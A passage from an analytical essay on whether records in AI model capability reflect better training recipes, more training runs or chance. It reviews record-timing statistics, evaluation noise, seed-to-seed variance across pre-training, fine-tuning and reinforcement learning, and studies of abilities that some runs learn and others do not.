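If the number of runs doubles each year and there is no drift, the rate is 50%. Adding a drift of *b* a year raises it to 1 − 1/(2 × 2.718), or about 82%. Other combinations of growth and drift give the same rates.

| Growth factor for runs, *a* | Drift per year, *c* | Years with a record |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | 50% |
| 1 | 0.69*b* | 50% |
| 2 | *b* | 82% |
| 5.44 | none | 82% |
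| 1 | 1.69*b* | 82% |

Someone who knows only the dates of the records can at best estimate the product *a* e^(*c*/*b*). For this distribution, even the best score from each year does not separate the effect of more runs from that of a higher centre. The best of *N* Gumbel draws has the same distribution as a single draw moved up by *b* ln *N*, so doubling the number of runs changes the best score in the same way as raising the centre by 0.69*b*. All three ways of getting an 82% record rate therefore produce the same pattern of yearly best scores, apart from a constant offset, but they differ in what an ordinary run can do.

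The timing problem also arises with distributions other than the Gumbel. In *On Record Indices and Record Times*, Borovkov and Pfeifer describe how to reproduce any sequence of record probabilities from one fixed distribution by choosing how many draws each period contains, as long as no record after the first is certain. For example, a record probability of one half in every year after the first requires 1, 1, 2, 4 and 8 runs in the first five years. The required numbers need not be whole, so they are best read as effective numbers of runs. Better recipes are therefore never necessary to explain when records fell. Erdil and Sevilla's objection to choosing the rate of attempts freely applies in full here, and Yin and Wang's finding that AI records outnumber those expected from a fixed distribution could reflect either better recipes or more runs.

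In *On the Records* (2017), Berdahl, Bhat and colleagues tested Yang's model on 171 record histories from sport, games, biology and technology. The model predicts exponentially distributed waits between records, and they rejected this for about 35% of the histories. For the rest, the fitted growth rates were at most 0.8% per time unit, which they took as a sign that something besides growing populations was at work. That inference is doubtful because it depends on the unit. A rate of 0.8% corresponds to an average wait of 125 units, and every history has at least ten records, so if the unit were a year, even the fastest history would span more than a thousand years. The unit is probably a day, and growth of 0.8% a day is about 18-fold a year. Steady drift with Gumbel draws also predicts exponential waits, so passing the test would not favour growth over drift.

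The timing of records could in principle help distinguish drift from growth in the number of runs. If only the number of runs grows, a record in one period doesn't affect the chance of a record in the next. With drift, it usually does. Wergen reports that records tend to cluster if the tail is heavier than exponential and to be spaced apart if it is lighter. But detecting this dependence takes a long series, and Gumbel draws don't show it even with drift.

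The scores of runs that set no record are much more informative than the list of records. Berdahl and colleagues looked at the hundred fastest finishers in each New York City Marathon. The course record fell by 15% in the first five years and by only another 5% over the next forty. From 1983, both the average time of the top hundred and the spread of their times began to increase, which the list of records does not show. An independent count of attempts would also help, but Wergen notes that this is hard to get in athletics because leaderboards usually keep only the best performances. Public lists of AI models have much the same gap.

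### How far a record beats the last one

If the tail of the distribution is known, the size of a new record can provide information that its date does not. Records keep improving even if athletes do not, so Gembris, Taylor and Suter, in *Evolution of athletic records* (2007), treat a new record as noteworthy only if it beats the old one by a large enough margin. They compared actual records with those expected from constant ability and found real improvement in 20–50% of the disciplines for which they examined world records. They assumed a normal distribution for this comparison, and large improvements would have been less surprising under a heavier tail.

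The exponential tail is again the simplest case. If runs finish one at a time and the share scoring above *s* is e^(−*s*/*b*), each new record beats the old one by a margin drawn from an exponential distribution with mean *b*, no matter how many records came before. About 5% of records beat the previous one by more than 3*b*, and 1% by more than 4.6*b*.

If scores are normally distributed, new records become rarer over time and tend to beat the previous record by less. Even in an endless sequence of draws, we would expect only about one record after the first to beat the previous one by a full standard deviation, and it would most likely come early.

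With a power-law tail, a new record exceeds *q* times the old one with probability *q*^(−*α*), so if *α* is 3, one record in eight at least doubles the old value. An exponential tail is much lighter. Wergen gives the rate at which exponential draws beat the old record by a fixed factor, and summing that rate for doublings gives an expected total of one doubling after the first draw, even if the sequence never ends.

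The next table compares four distributions with different tails over the same stretch, from the 101st run to the 1,000th. All have the same standard deviation and no drift. The expected number of records is 2.3 in every row, because the timing of records doesn't depend on the tail.

| Distribution | Expected records | Of these, ahead by at least 1 standard deviation | Ahead by at least 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
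| Even spread (bounded) | 2.3 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| Normal | 2.3 | 0.085 | 0.00001 |
| Exponential | 2.3 | 0.85 | 0.11 |
| Power law, *α* = 3 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 0.78 |

Beating the old record by three standard deviations would be nearly impossible under a normal distribution and unusual but believable under an exponential one. Under the power law, about a third of all records would have a lead that large. So luck alone can plausibly explain a large jump only if the distribution's tail is at least as heavy as the exponential's.

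The margins also look larger if outsiders see only the best run of each year. If the number of Gumbel draws doubles every year and there is no drift, the frontier rises by an average of 0.69*b* a year. Only half of the years bring a record, so the average record beats the old one by 1.39*b*. Adding a drift of *b* a year raises the frontier's average gain to 1.69*b* a year and the share of years with a record to 82%, so the average margin becomes 2.07*b*. An outsider who compared these margins with those of single runs would overestimate how erratic training is.

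The measuring scale doesn't affect when records fall, but it does affect their margins. In the earlier time-horizon example, each additional six points doubles the horizon, and only a quarter as many runs get that far. A new record therefore beats the old one by about 4.3 points on average, however high the old record was, and one new record in four at least doubles the time horizon.

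## How much runs of the same recipe differ

The best of a thousand normally distributed runs lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so a ten-point jump through luck alone would need a standard deviation of about three points. Researchers have measured this spread for small models and for the cheaper stages of training by repeating one recipe with different random seeds. But the scores also contain noise from the test, so the measured spread tends to overstate how much the models differ.

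### How noise creates a false winner

If the noise is unrelated to how good a run is, the variances (squared standard deviations) add up:

variance of measured scores = *σ*² + *τ*²

Here *σ* is the run-to-run spread and *τ* is the standard deviation of the evaluation noise.

Suppose ten runs produce equally good models, each with a 60% chance of answering any question correctly. On a test with 200 questions, *τ* is √(0.6 × 0.4/200), or 3.5 percentage points. The best-scoring model of the ten gets 65.3% on average, so it appears to be five points better than a typical run. On 200 new questions, the same model would average 60%.

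Noise of this size also hides real differences. If *σ* is one point, the top scorer of the ten is expected to lead the average by 5.5 points on the test. On average, only a fraction *σ*²/(*σ*² + *τ*²) of that lead is real, which is one thirteenth, or 0.4 points.

The noise shrinks if some questions are easy for every run and others hard for every run. If all ten models always solve 100 of the questions, never solve another 60, and have an even chance on the other 40, they still average 60%. But *τ* falls to 1.6 points, and the false lead to 2.4.

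Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, divides evaluation noise into two parts. Prediction noise arises because a language model generates its words partly at random, so its answer to the same question can vary. Data noise arises because the test's questions are only a sample of those it could have included. Averaging several answers to each question reduces only prediction noise. Wang found that prediction noise is usually the larger of the two when two models answer the same questions, so averaging helps a lot. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half the problems must differ by 11 points to pass the usual significance test in a simple comparison. Comparing them problem by problem and averaging repeated answers lowers this threshold to 2 to 4 points.

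Small tests can be very noisy. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models 20 times each on the same tests, changing only the seed used to generate answers. Scores varied by 5 to 15 points, and they varied most on two mathematics competitions with 30 and 40 questions. A single question on the shorter one is worth 3.3 points.

Test noise was also a problem before large language models. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) trained models on five image, text and biology tasks and varied one source of randomness at a time, with 200 seeds for each. Resampling the data caused the most variance, mostly because the test sets were limited in size. Changing the initial weights generally caused less than half as much variance, about the same as changing the order of the data.

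### Lucky seeds that do not stay lucky

A direct check is to see whether a run that scores unusually well on one set of questions also does so on new ones. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) did this with 60,000 small image classifiers trained on the same recipe. Their average accuracy was 94.42%, and the best and worst differed by 1.4 points. Jordan then split the test images into two halves. The quarter of runs that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, and the top run on the first half was no better than average on the second.

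Jordan also derived an estimate of the real spread from the answers to individual questions:

*σ*² ≈ *n*/(*n* − 1) × (variance of test accuracy − variance expected from independent errors)

Here *n* is the number of test questions, and the second term in the brackets is the variance that accuracy would have if mistakes on different questions were independent. Across the 60,000 runs, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.149 points, compared with the 0.145 that independent mistakes would produce, so the estimate of *σ* is only 0.033 points. If true accuracy is normally distributed across runs, the best of ten thousand runs would be only 0.13 points above average.

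Jordan found larger real differences in several situations. With 4 passes over the data instead of 64, the real spread was 0.52 points. Doubling the best learning rate increased the real variance about fivefold. Jordan conjectures that the best learning rate is the largest one that does not cause runs to diverge in quality. If that is true in general, tuning a recipe well also removes much of the real variation between its runs.

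Runs also differed more on unfamiliar test data. Jordan trained 1,000 classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and estimated a real spread of 0.034 points on similar photographs but 0.257 on sketches. The change from photographs to sketches may be comparable to giving a language model work unlike anything in its training data.

Another reason these results may not carry over to language models is that the small spread appeared after 64 passes over the data, whereas the Pythia models were trained for about one. In that respect, language models may be closer to Jordan's short runs.

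### Repeated pre-training

Pre-training is the long first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. Repeating it is expensive, and the early experiments used small models. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) introduced 25 versions of BERT-Base, a language model for analysing text, each trained with different initial weights and a different data order. It also provided a statistical method for checking how much a finding depends on the pre-training seed.

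The PolyPythias runs extend this to models that generate text. Counting the five original Pythia runs, there are ten runs at each of five sizes, 50 in all. Van der Wal and colleagues gave them eight multiple-choice tests, but on four of these every size did no better than guessing. On the other four, they treated a run as an outlier if its accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for its size. The only outliers were the two runs with 410 million parameters whose prediction error had spiked.

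Both outliers were worse than their peers. To see whether training histories could predict final accuracy, van der Wal and colleagues fitted a regression to the ten runs of that size. The two outliers had coefficients of −2.80 and −0.57, and the other eight were between 0.29 and 0.49. None of the ten runs was exceptionally good, so the two failures increase the standard deviation without making the best run any better. With that standard deviation, the formula for the best of many normal draws would predict high scores for which these ten runs give no evidence.

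A developer could not have saved much by stopping the weak runs early. Their weights began to change in unusual ways long before their scores fell, but predicting final accuracy reliably required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

The runs agreed more on individual answers early in training than at the end, perhaps because they all made the same mistakes at first. Their final agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect, so two models can have the same score but solve partly different questions.

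A larger experiment gives similar results. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), Madaan, Singh and colleagues trained ten 7-billion-parameter models with the Llama 2 architecture, using the same data in the same order and changing only the initial weights. The table shows five of their tests. The last column uses the formula from the 200-question example to calculate the most noise that independent errors could cause.

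| Test | Questions | Average score | Standard deviation over ten seeds | Largest noise from independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 10,042 | 70.1 | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1,165 | 39.7 | 0.87 | 1.43 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1,319 | 4.1 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 11.9 | 1.75 | 2.53 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 78.8 | 2.04 | 4.09 |

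Chance errors could account for all of the variation between seeds in every row. They may account for less, because real questions differ in difficulty, and we would need the answers to individual questions to find out. If all of the variation were real, the best of a thousand runs would lead by about 0.4 points on HellaSwag and 5.7 points, or nine programming problems, on HumanEval.

The models were probably more alike than their HumanEval scores suggest. Madaan and colleagues also used a continuous measure based on the probability each model gave to a correct solution. Its standard deviation was less than 1% of its average, compared with 15% for the share of problems solved. The spread also stayed fairly constant as the models improved during training.

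Ten full runs of a large model are usually too expensive. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) looked for a cheaper indicator of how much runs differ, using 20 models of one billion parameters. Half of the models differed in their initial weights and half in their data order. The tests whose scores varied most between seeds were generally also those whose scores fluctuated most near the end of a single run. A developer with only one run can therefore identify tests likely to be sensitive to the seed.

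An average over many tests varies less than its parts. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) reports averages over ten tests of 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6 for three runs of a 1.6-billion-parameter model, a standard deviation of 0.1 points. The standard deviation on single tests was as high as 0.9. If the variation on each test were independent, the average would have a standard deviation of about 0.16. The observed value is no larger than that, so there is no sign that any of the runs was better across the board. But all three runs continued from the same checkpoint and repeated only the last 10% of training, with different data, so they probably understate the variation between independent runs.

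By contrast, Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026), in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, found that the seed could reverse the result of an experiment. They tested training a model on artificial strings of matching brackets before ordinary text, which an earlier study had reported could reduce the training text needed by up to a third. For their smallest model, they tried 48 combinations of language, bracket pattern and text encoding, with three seeds each. The method helped with every seed in 20 combinations, hurt with every seed in 6, and helped with some seeds but hurt with others in the remaining 22.

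This is strong evidence against trusting a single comparison, but weaker evidence that some runs are much more capable. The measure was how much more or less text a model needed to reach the same prediction error. Prediction error falls slowly near the end of training, so a tiny difference in error can correspond to a lot of text. The models were also undertrained, with fewer than three tokens (word pieces) per parameter, when about 20 is closer to normal. Jordan's short runs suggest that real differences between runs may be larger that early in training.

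### Fine-tuning

The largest difference between runs in these experiments comes from fine-tuning. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* describes three runs that adapted a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek and differed only in their seed. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a range of 7.7 points with a standard deviation of 4.4.

With a spread that wide, the best of a hundred draws from a normal distribution would be 11 points above the average. But the original model scored 77.2 on the same test before fine-tuning, higher than all three runs, and none of the 15 fine-tuned versions in the project beat it. The seed determined how much the score fell, so picking the best run would only have picked the smallest loss.

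The low score also came from the model leaving out the requested answer line in 41% of cases, compared with 3% and 10% for the other seeds. Its logic score was about 20 points lower. If the three parts of the test count equally, logic alone accounts for 6.9 points of the 7.5-point gap between this run and the first.

Jordan also found substantial real variation between fine-tuning runs, but only for one of two models. Each model was trained 1,000 times to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The standard deviation of test scores was 0.80 points for BERT-Base and 2.24 for the larger BERT-Large. Jordan estimates that real differences between the trained models account for a standard deviation of only 0.21 points for BERT-Base, but 2.08 for BERT-Large. Training BERT-Large several times and keeping the best model is therefore worthwhile. However, Jordan treats its variation as a pathological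 instability, and mentions earlier work that reduced it by raising the learning rate gradually and training for longer with smaller steps. A developer who changed the recipe in this way would have less reason to try many seeds.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training reinforces the attempts that score well. Chance affects which attempts the model makes, so this stage could amplify small differences between runs.

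Runs of the same recipe can differ widely when a program learns from scratch. In *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024) trained a program 250 times, with the same settings each time, to balance a pole on a moving cart. About 70% of the runs scored around 20 and the rest around 250. Language models usually begin reinforcement learning with far more skill, and their average scores have differed much less between runs.

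Several papers repeated this stage with three seeds, usually to check that a new method was really better. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) and *QLPO* (2026) did this with models that reason in text, and *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) with models that write code. *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) and *PRIOR* (2026) used models that also process images. The table gives the standard deviation between seeds. Where a paper compares a new training method with the standard one, the figure is for the standard one. The last column shows how far the best of a hundred runs would lead if scores were normally distributed and all the variation were real.

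| Source | Model size | Score | Standard deviation, in points | Expected lead of the best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Illusion of Diversity* | 1.5 billion | Six mathematics tests | 0.46 | 1.2 |
| *The Illusion of Diversity* | 7 billion | Six mathematics tests | 0.44 | 1.1 |
| *QLPO* | 3 billion | Five tests | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| *QLPO* | 7 billion | Five tests | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* | 9 billion | 14 tests | 0.32 | 0.8 |
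| *PRIOR* | 7 billion | Five tests, first starting model | 0.19 | 0.5 |
| *PRIOR* | 7 billion | Five tests, second starting model | 1.08 | 2.7 |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | 7 billion | Hard programming problems | 0.7–1.0 | 1.8–2.5 |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | 32 billion | Hard programming problems | 0.2–0.5 | 0.5–1.3 |

The two rows for *PRIOR* show that the starting point can greatly affect how much runs differ. The two sets of runs started from different fine-tuned versions of the same base model, and their spreads differed by a factor of more than five. In the more variable set, the standard deviation reached 3.4 points on one chart-reading test.

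Changing the recipe sometimes had a larger effect than changing the seed, but not always. In *QLPO*, the new method raised average accuracy by only 0.3 points for one model and 0.4 for the other, less than the standard deviation between seeds. In *The Illusion of Diversity*, the new method raised the smaller model's average score by 2.2 points. With a standard deviation of 0.46, a run of the old method would score that far above its average only about once in a million tries. This figure is unreliable, though, because a standard deviation estimated from three runs is very imprecise. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* gives a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7 for its estimated standard deviation of 4.4. That is roughly half to six times the estimate, and the same factors apply to any three normally distributed runs. If the true standard deviation in *The Illusion of Diversity* were twice the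 estimate, about one run in 120 would score that far above average.

In larger reinforcement-learning experiments, too, the recipe could matter more than the seed. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) estimated the success rate that a model would approach if training continued indefinitely. The estimates for three independent runs of one recipe agreed to within about 2 percentage points, whereas using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the estimate from 52% to 61%. Progress within a run was also predictable, with a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) closely matching the next 50,000.

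Some measures vary more between runs than average accuracy does. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) reports how often a 7-billion-parameter model solved competition problems in one attempt and in at least one of 256 attempts. With the standard training method, the three seeds ranged from 7.6% to 8.7% for one attempt and from 43.3% to 47.8% for 256. The seed with the lowest score for one attempt had the highest for 256, so which run is luckiest depends on how many attempts the model gets. The percentages are consistent with a test of 90 problems, on which the wider gap would be only four problems. In *QLPO*, average response length had a standard deviation of about 12% between seeds, although accuracy varied by less than a point. A lucky run could therefore be cheaper to use without being more accurate.

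### From small models to the frontier

These experiments mostly suggest a spread of about 0.1 to 1 point for broad average scores. Even with a spread of 1 point, the best of a thousand runs would score only 3.2 points higher than a typical one if scores were normally distributed, and few developers could train a large model that many times. Premise 1 is therefore weak if it refers only to variation from the seed in scores that cover many skills. The spread is wider for single tests, unfamiliar tasks and success over many attempts, but the tests that vary most are often short, and much of their variation may be noise.

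Reinforcement learning is the most plausible stage for a developer to benefit from a lucky run, mainly because the developer can repeat it from one base model at a fraction of the cost of pre-training. But the better runs in these experiments were only slightly above average, and some or all of their lead may be evaluation noise. Results can vary more across fine-tuning runs, but in the clearest recent case the wider spread came from a run that went wrong.

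No one seems to have published repeated full training runs at frontier scale. The largest models covered here had 7 billion parameters in studies of pre-training and 35 billion in studies of later stages. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, the larger model varied less between seeds, which fits the earlier finding by Fehlauer and colleagues that the predictions of larger models converge late in training. But BERT-Large was less stable than BERT-Base, and the only PolyPythias outliers were at the largest size. These exceptions seem to reflect unstable training, which a frontier developer has strong reasons to prevent. It therefore seems more likely than not that seeds matter less for broad scores at the frontier, but this extrapolates across a large gap in size.

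A small standard deviation also doesn't rule out rare successes. If one run in ten turned out much better than the rest, a sample of three runs would include no such run 73% of the time, and a sample of ten would include none 35% of the time. If the rate were one in a hundred, even a sample of 50 would include none 61% of the time. Averaging across tests makes such a success harder to notice, because a 20-point gain on one of 14 tests raises the overall score by only 1.4 points.

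## Abilities that some runs learn and others do not

On some tasks, runs with the same recipe split into a group that learns the task and a group that does not, with few runs in between (a bimodal distribution). When successful runs are rare, the first one will look like a sudden jump even though the recipe has not changed. Most of the evidence comes from a debate about why larger language models seem to gain some abilities abruptly.

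### Three explanations for sudden abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On this view, no one can predict such an ability by extrapolating from smaller models. In the paper's examples, performance stays close to guessing until models reach a certain size, then rises sharply. OpenAI's GPT-3 models could barely do three-digit addition until they reached 13 billion parameters, while Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion. On a test that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing, but Google's PaLM beat guessing at 540 billion parameters.

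The critical size also depends on how a model is built and trained. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did better than chance on 14 tasks where LaMDA and GPT-3 models more than twice its size did not. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and architecture as possible reasons. Each point on their graphs is a single model, though, so the graphs can't show how much of a result is due to size and how much is due to luck in that training run.

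*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score answers. Suppose an answer is five tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability *q*, independently of the others. The whole answer is then right with probability *q*⁵. As *q* rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, the share of correct answers rises from 3% to 17% to 59%, while the average number of wrong tokens falls steadily from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. If *q* is 25%, the model gets about one answer in a thousand right, so it will usually score zero on a test with 100 questions.

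"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" used GPT-3's arithmetic to test whether apparent jumps in ability come from how performance is measured. Counting wrong digits instead of requiring a perfect answer showed steady improvement rather than a jump, and with more test questions even the smallest models scored above chance. On BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, two all-or-nothing measures accounted for over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. Rescoring some of LaMDA's results with a measure that gives partial credit for confidence in the right option made the jumps disappear. Selection may also contribute, because about 220 tasks, 40 measures and 10 model families make 88,000 combinations, some of which could show a jump by chance.

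The 92% describes where researchers had reported jumps. It doesn't show that all of them would vanish under another measure, and Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities. Some jumps do seem to remain when the measure changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' scores on two multiple-choice exams during training. Scores began to improve only once the models' prediction error had fallen below a certain level, and this was also true under two continuous measures.

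A jump that comes from how an ability is measured can still matter in practice. Suppose one run gets each step of a 100-step task right 98% of the time, another run gets each step right 99% of the time, and a single error ruins the result. The first run completes the task 13% of the time and the second 37%. A small difference between seeds can become a large difference in what the models can do, even if neither run learned anything the other didn't.

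Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) offered a third explanation in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* and developed it further in the 2026 version, *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They propose that the success probability, the chance that one run of a given recipe learns a given ability, changes smoothly with model size. Researchers usually train one model at each size, and that model either has the ability or lacks it, so they see a jump.

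Suppose that 1%, 10%, 50%, 90% and 99% of runs learn a task at five increasing model sizes. A researcher who trains one model at each size has an 88% chance of seeing a single clean switch from failure to success. The switch comes at the third size in 40% of cases and at the fourth in another 40%, so two researchers using the same training recipe could easily report different critical sizes. A developer who trains ten models at each size and keeps the best has a 65% chance of a success at the second size, where only 10% of runs succeed. Keeping the best model would therefore make the ability appear at a smaller size than it does in a typical run.

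### Hundreds of runs on small tasks

To see the whole distribution, Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, from hundreds of seeds on two artificial tasks. The first was adding long numbers, written with their digits in reverse order and with markers for their positions. The models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit ones. The second task was counting from one number to another. The models trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and were tested on sequences of 60. The team did 200 runs at each model size for addition and 250 for counting.

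On addition, all of the smallest models failed on the longer numbers. A separate cluster of highly successful runs appeared abruptly once the models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer. (An attention head selects which earlier tokens the model draws on.) Beyond that point, the share of runs that got at least 20% of the sums right generally rose gradually with size, as did the average accuracy of those runs. But the most common result switched suddenly from failure to success at a larger size, so someone who trained only one model at each size would probably have overestimated how large a model must be to learn the task.

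Zhao and colleagues also drew a curve through the runs that shared a seed number across network sizes. Some of these curves jumped sharply, while others rose steadily. But the same seed produces unrelated weights in networks of different sizes, so each curve is a series of separate draws.

Larger networks were not always more likely to succeed. On the counting task, the share of successful runs first fell and then rose as the networks got wider. The successful runs kept improving, but the average over all runs fell for a while because fewer runs succeeded.

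All-or-nothing scoring does not explain the two clusters. Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the lowest probability that a model gave to any correct token in a sequence, averaged over many sequences. Runs still formed two clusters on both tasks, particularly clearly for addition. The failed runs on the counting task were more spread out.

### Exam questions and grammar

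The same paper includes an experiment with real language models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Zhao and colleagues gave the last attention layer and the output layer new random weights instead of repeating the full training, then trained the whole model further on a mixture of news text and exam questions. They did this 80 times for a model with half a billion parameters, and 20 times per mixture for one with 1.5 billion. They tested the models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects.

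The MMLU results formed clusters. Measuring prediction error on the test instead of accuracy did not remove these clusters, and it revealed more among weak models with similar accuracy. However, prediction error on the training text had a single smooth peak across the 80 runs, so a developer who watched only that error would not have seen that the runs had split into clusters.

In another experiment, small models learned to turn statements into questions. English moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, so "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" becomes "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A simpler rule, moving whichever auxiliary comes first, works for many shorter sentences but fails here. Every example question in the training data fitted both rules. Other sentences in the data gave indirect hints, and Zhao and colleagues varied how many favoured the correct rule, with 80 seeds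 for each setting.

When 10% of these sentences favoured the correct rule, some runs got none of the unfamiliar questions right and others got 80–100%. Even when all of the hints pointed to the correct rule, a few runs learned the wrong one. Larger models applied a rule more consistently, but which rule they learned still depended on chance. With three layers, runs clustered at about 70% accuracy, and few were perfect. With six, most runs got everything right and some got everything wrong. A statistical test confirmed that the six-layer results had more than one peak.

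Runs that had learned either rule would do almost perfectly on questions like those in training. They would differ only on unfamiliar sentences, which is consistent with Jordan's finding that image classifiers differed more on sketches than on photographs. A developer can identify the lucky runs only if the test includes the kind of new problem on which runs differ.

Runs can also fall into two clusters in reinforcement learning, as they did for the program that balanced a pole on a cart. *Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving* (O'Keeffe, 2026) describes a small program for solving equations. At ten times the original scale, its runs either learned the task or got stuck in a bad strategy.

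These results are good evidence that bimodal outcomes exist, but weaker evidence that they are common in frontier models. The addition, counting and grammar models were tiny, and each learned one narrow task. In the Qwen2.5 experiment, most of the network started from the same trained weights in every run, so the runs show how luck affects relearning the last steps of an ability, not how it affects full pre-training. MMLU requires subject knowledge and the ability to answer in the right format, and Zhao and colleagues attribute the sudden improvement to the format. Some of the clusters may therefore separate models that learned to answer multiple-choice questions from models that did not.

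By contrast, in the ten full pre-training runs with 7 billion parameters by Madaan and colleagues, scores on the five tests described earlier varied no more than chance errors could explain. This rules out two distant clusters among those ten runs, but a success that occurs once in a hundred runs would probably not have shown up.

### Random timing within a run

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for sudden abilities in ordinary language models without resetting any weights. They used the PolyPythias suite, which has ten runs at each model size and 154 checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at different points in training) for each run. The checkpoints let them see when an ability appeared as well as whether it did.

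In a string-copying task, the prompt contained a sequence of characters followed by the same sequence without its last character, and the model had to supply the missing one. At 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten runs learned to do this by the end of training, but at smaller sizes, some runs never did. The runs that succeeded learned it at widely different times, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

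The change was abrupt within each run. The probability of the correct answer stayed very low and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. For most of training, checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, out of 143,000 steps in total. Probability is a continuous measure, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot have produced the jump.

Baherwani and colleagues found a likely mechanism. Before the jump, the relevant attention heads spread their attention fairly evenly over the text. Afterwards, some had specific patterns, such as attending to the previous token or to the token that the model should copy. To test whether these patterns caused the improvement, they copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the checkpoint just after the jump into the checkpoint just before it. This recovered most of the improvement with the rest of the earlier model unchanged. They found similar behaviour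 when models had to complete a word seen earlier, continue a numbered list, or work out which of two people in a sentence receives something.

Further experiments with artificial data support this explanation. In one task, each output bit depended on 8 of 16 input bits, and a small transformer made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. When Baherwani and colleagues steered its attention towards the right bits, it learned the task in under 1,000 steps, so the main difficulty was finding those bits rather than doing the calculation.

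However, an ability may not appear all at once. Different examples of the copying task became solvable at different times in the same run, so a score averaged over many examples would rise more gradually than success on any one of them. All ten runs with 410 million parameters solved the main example, but only seven solved every example that Baherwani and colleagues tried. The models had fewer than a billion parameters and the abilities were elementary, so the results may not apply to tasks like writing a large program.

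If an ability appears at a random time, the success probability can be read as the chance that it appears before training ends. Suppose that the ability is equally likely to appear at each step until it does, and that the average wait is ten times the length of a training run. About 9.5% of runs then have the ability at the end. Training twice as long raises this to 18%. In this simple case, two runs of the original length give the same 18% chance that at least one learns the ability. Random timing also means that a test partway through a run can miss an ability that appears soon afterwards, which matters for testing at checkpoints, discussed later.

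### Why larger models may succeed more often

Baherwani and colleagues found that adding attention heads consistently improved learning on both of their artificial tasks. They suggest that each head searches separately for a useful pattern, so more heads give the model more chances to find it. If each of *w* heads independently succeeds with probability *q*, and one success is enough, the success probability of the whole run is

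*p* = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*w*

If *q* is 0.1%, a model with 100 heads learns the ability 9.5% of the time, one with 1,000 heads 63% of the time and one with 3,000 heads 95% of the time. Real abilities often need several heads to work together, so this formula is at best a rough guide. But it shows that the probability of success can rise smoothly with the number of heads even though each run either succeeds or fails.

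In *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023) studied the same idea by training simple networks on a puzzle. A few switches out of many control a light, and flipping any one of those few always changes it. The network must learn from examples which switches matter, which is hard because knowing the positions of only some of those switches reveals nothing about the light. For each combination of network width and amount of data, they trained 50 networks and counted how many succeeded. Wider networks could succeed with less data.

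They also proved a limit on this kind of learning. For the hardest versions of the puzzle, the probability of success is at most proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training steps times, roughly, the number of examples. Doubling any of these doubles the limit. In this sense luck is another resource, because a developer short of computing power or data can partly compensate by trying more seeds.

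If large models work similarly, much of the luck that separates small runs would average out inside a single large one. Large enough models might then routinely learn an ability that only one small run in a hundred learns. Chance would matter most for abilities at the edge of what current models can learn, which are also the most likely to set records. But greater scale may not always make learning more reliable, since wider networks were sometimes less likely to succeed at the counting task.

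### A model with two clusters

Let *F*₀ be the distribution of scores among runs that fail to learn an ability, and *F*₁ the distribution among runs that learn it. If a run succeeds with probability *p*, the distribution of its score is a mixture of the two:

*F*(*x*) = (1 − *p*)*F*₀(*x*) + *pF*₁(*x*)

All of *n* independent runs fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and therefore

P(at least one success in *n* runs) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

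If *p* is 1%, ten runs all fail 90% of the time, while 300 runs include at least one success 95% of the time.

To see the effect on the frontier, suppose one run in a hundred succeeds. Failed runs have the same normal distribution as in the earlier example, with a centre of 60 and a spread of 2, and successful runs are centred on 75 with the same spread.

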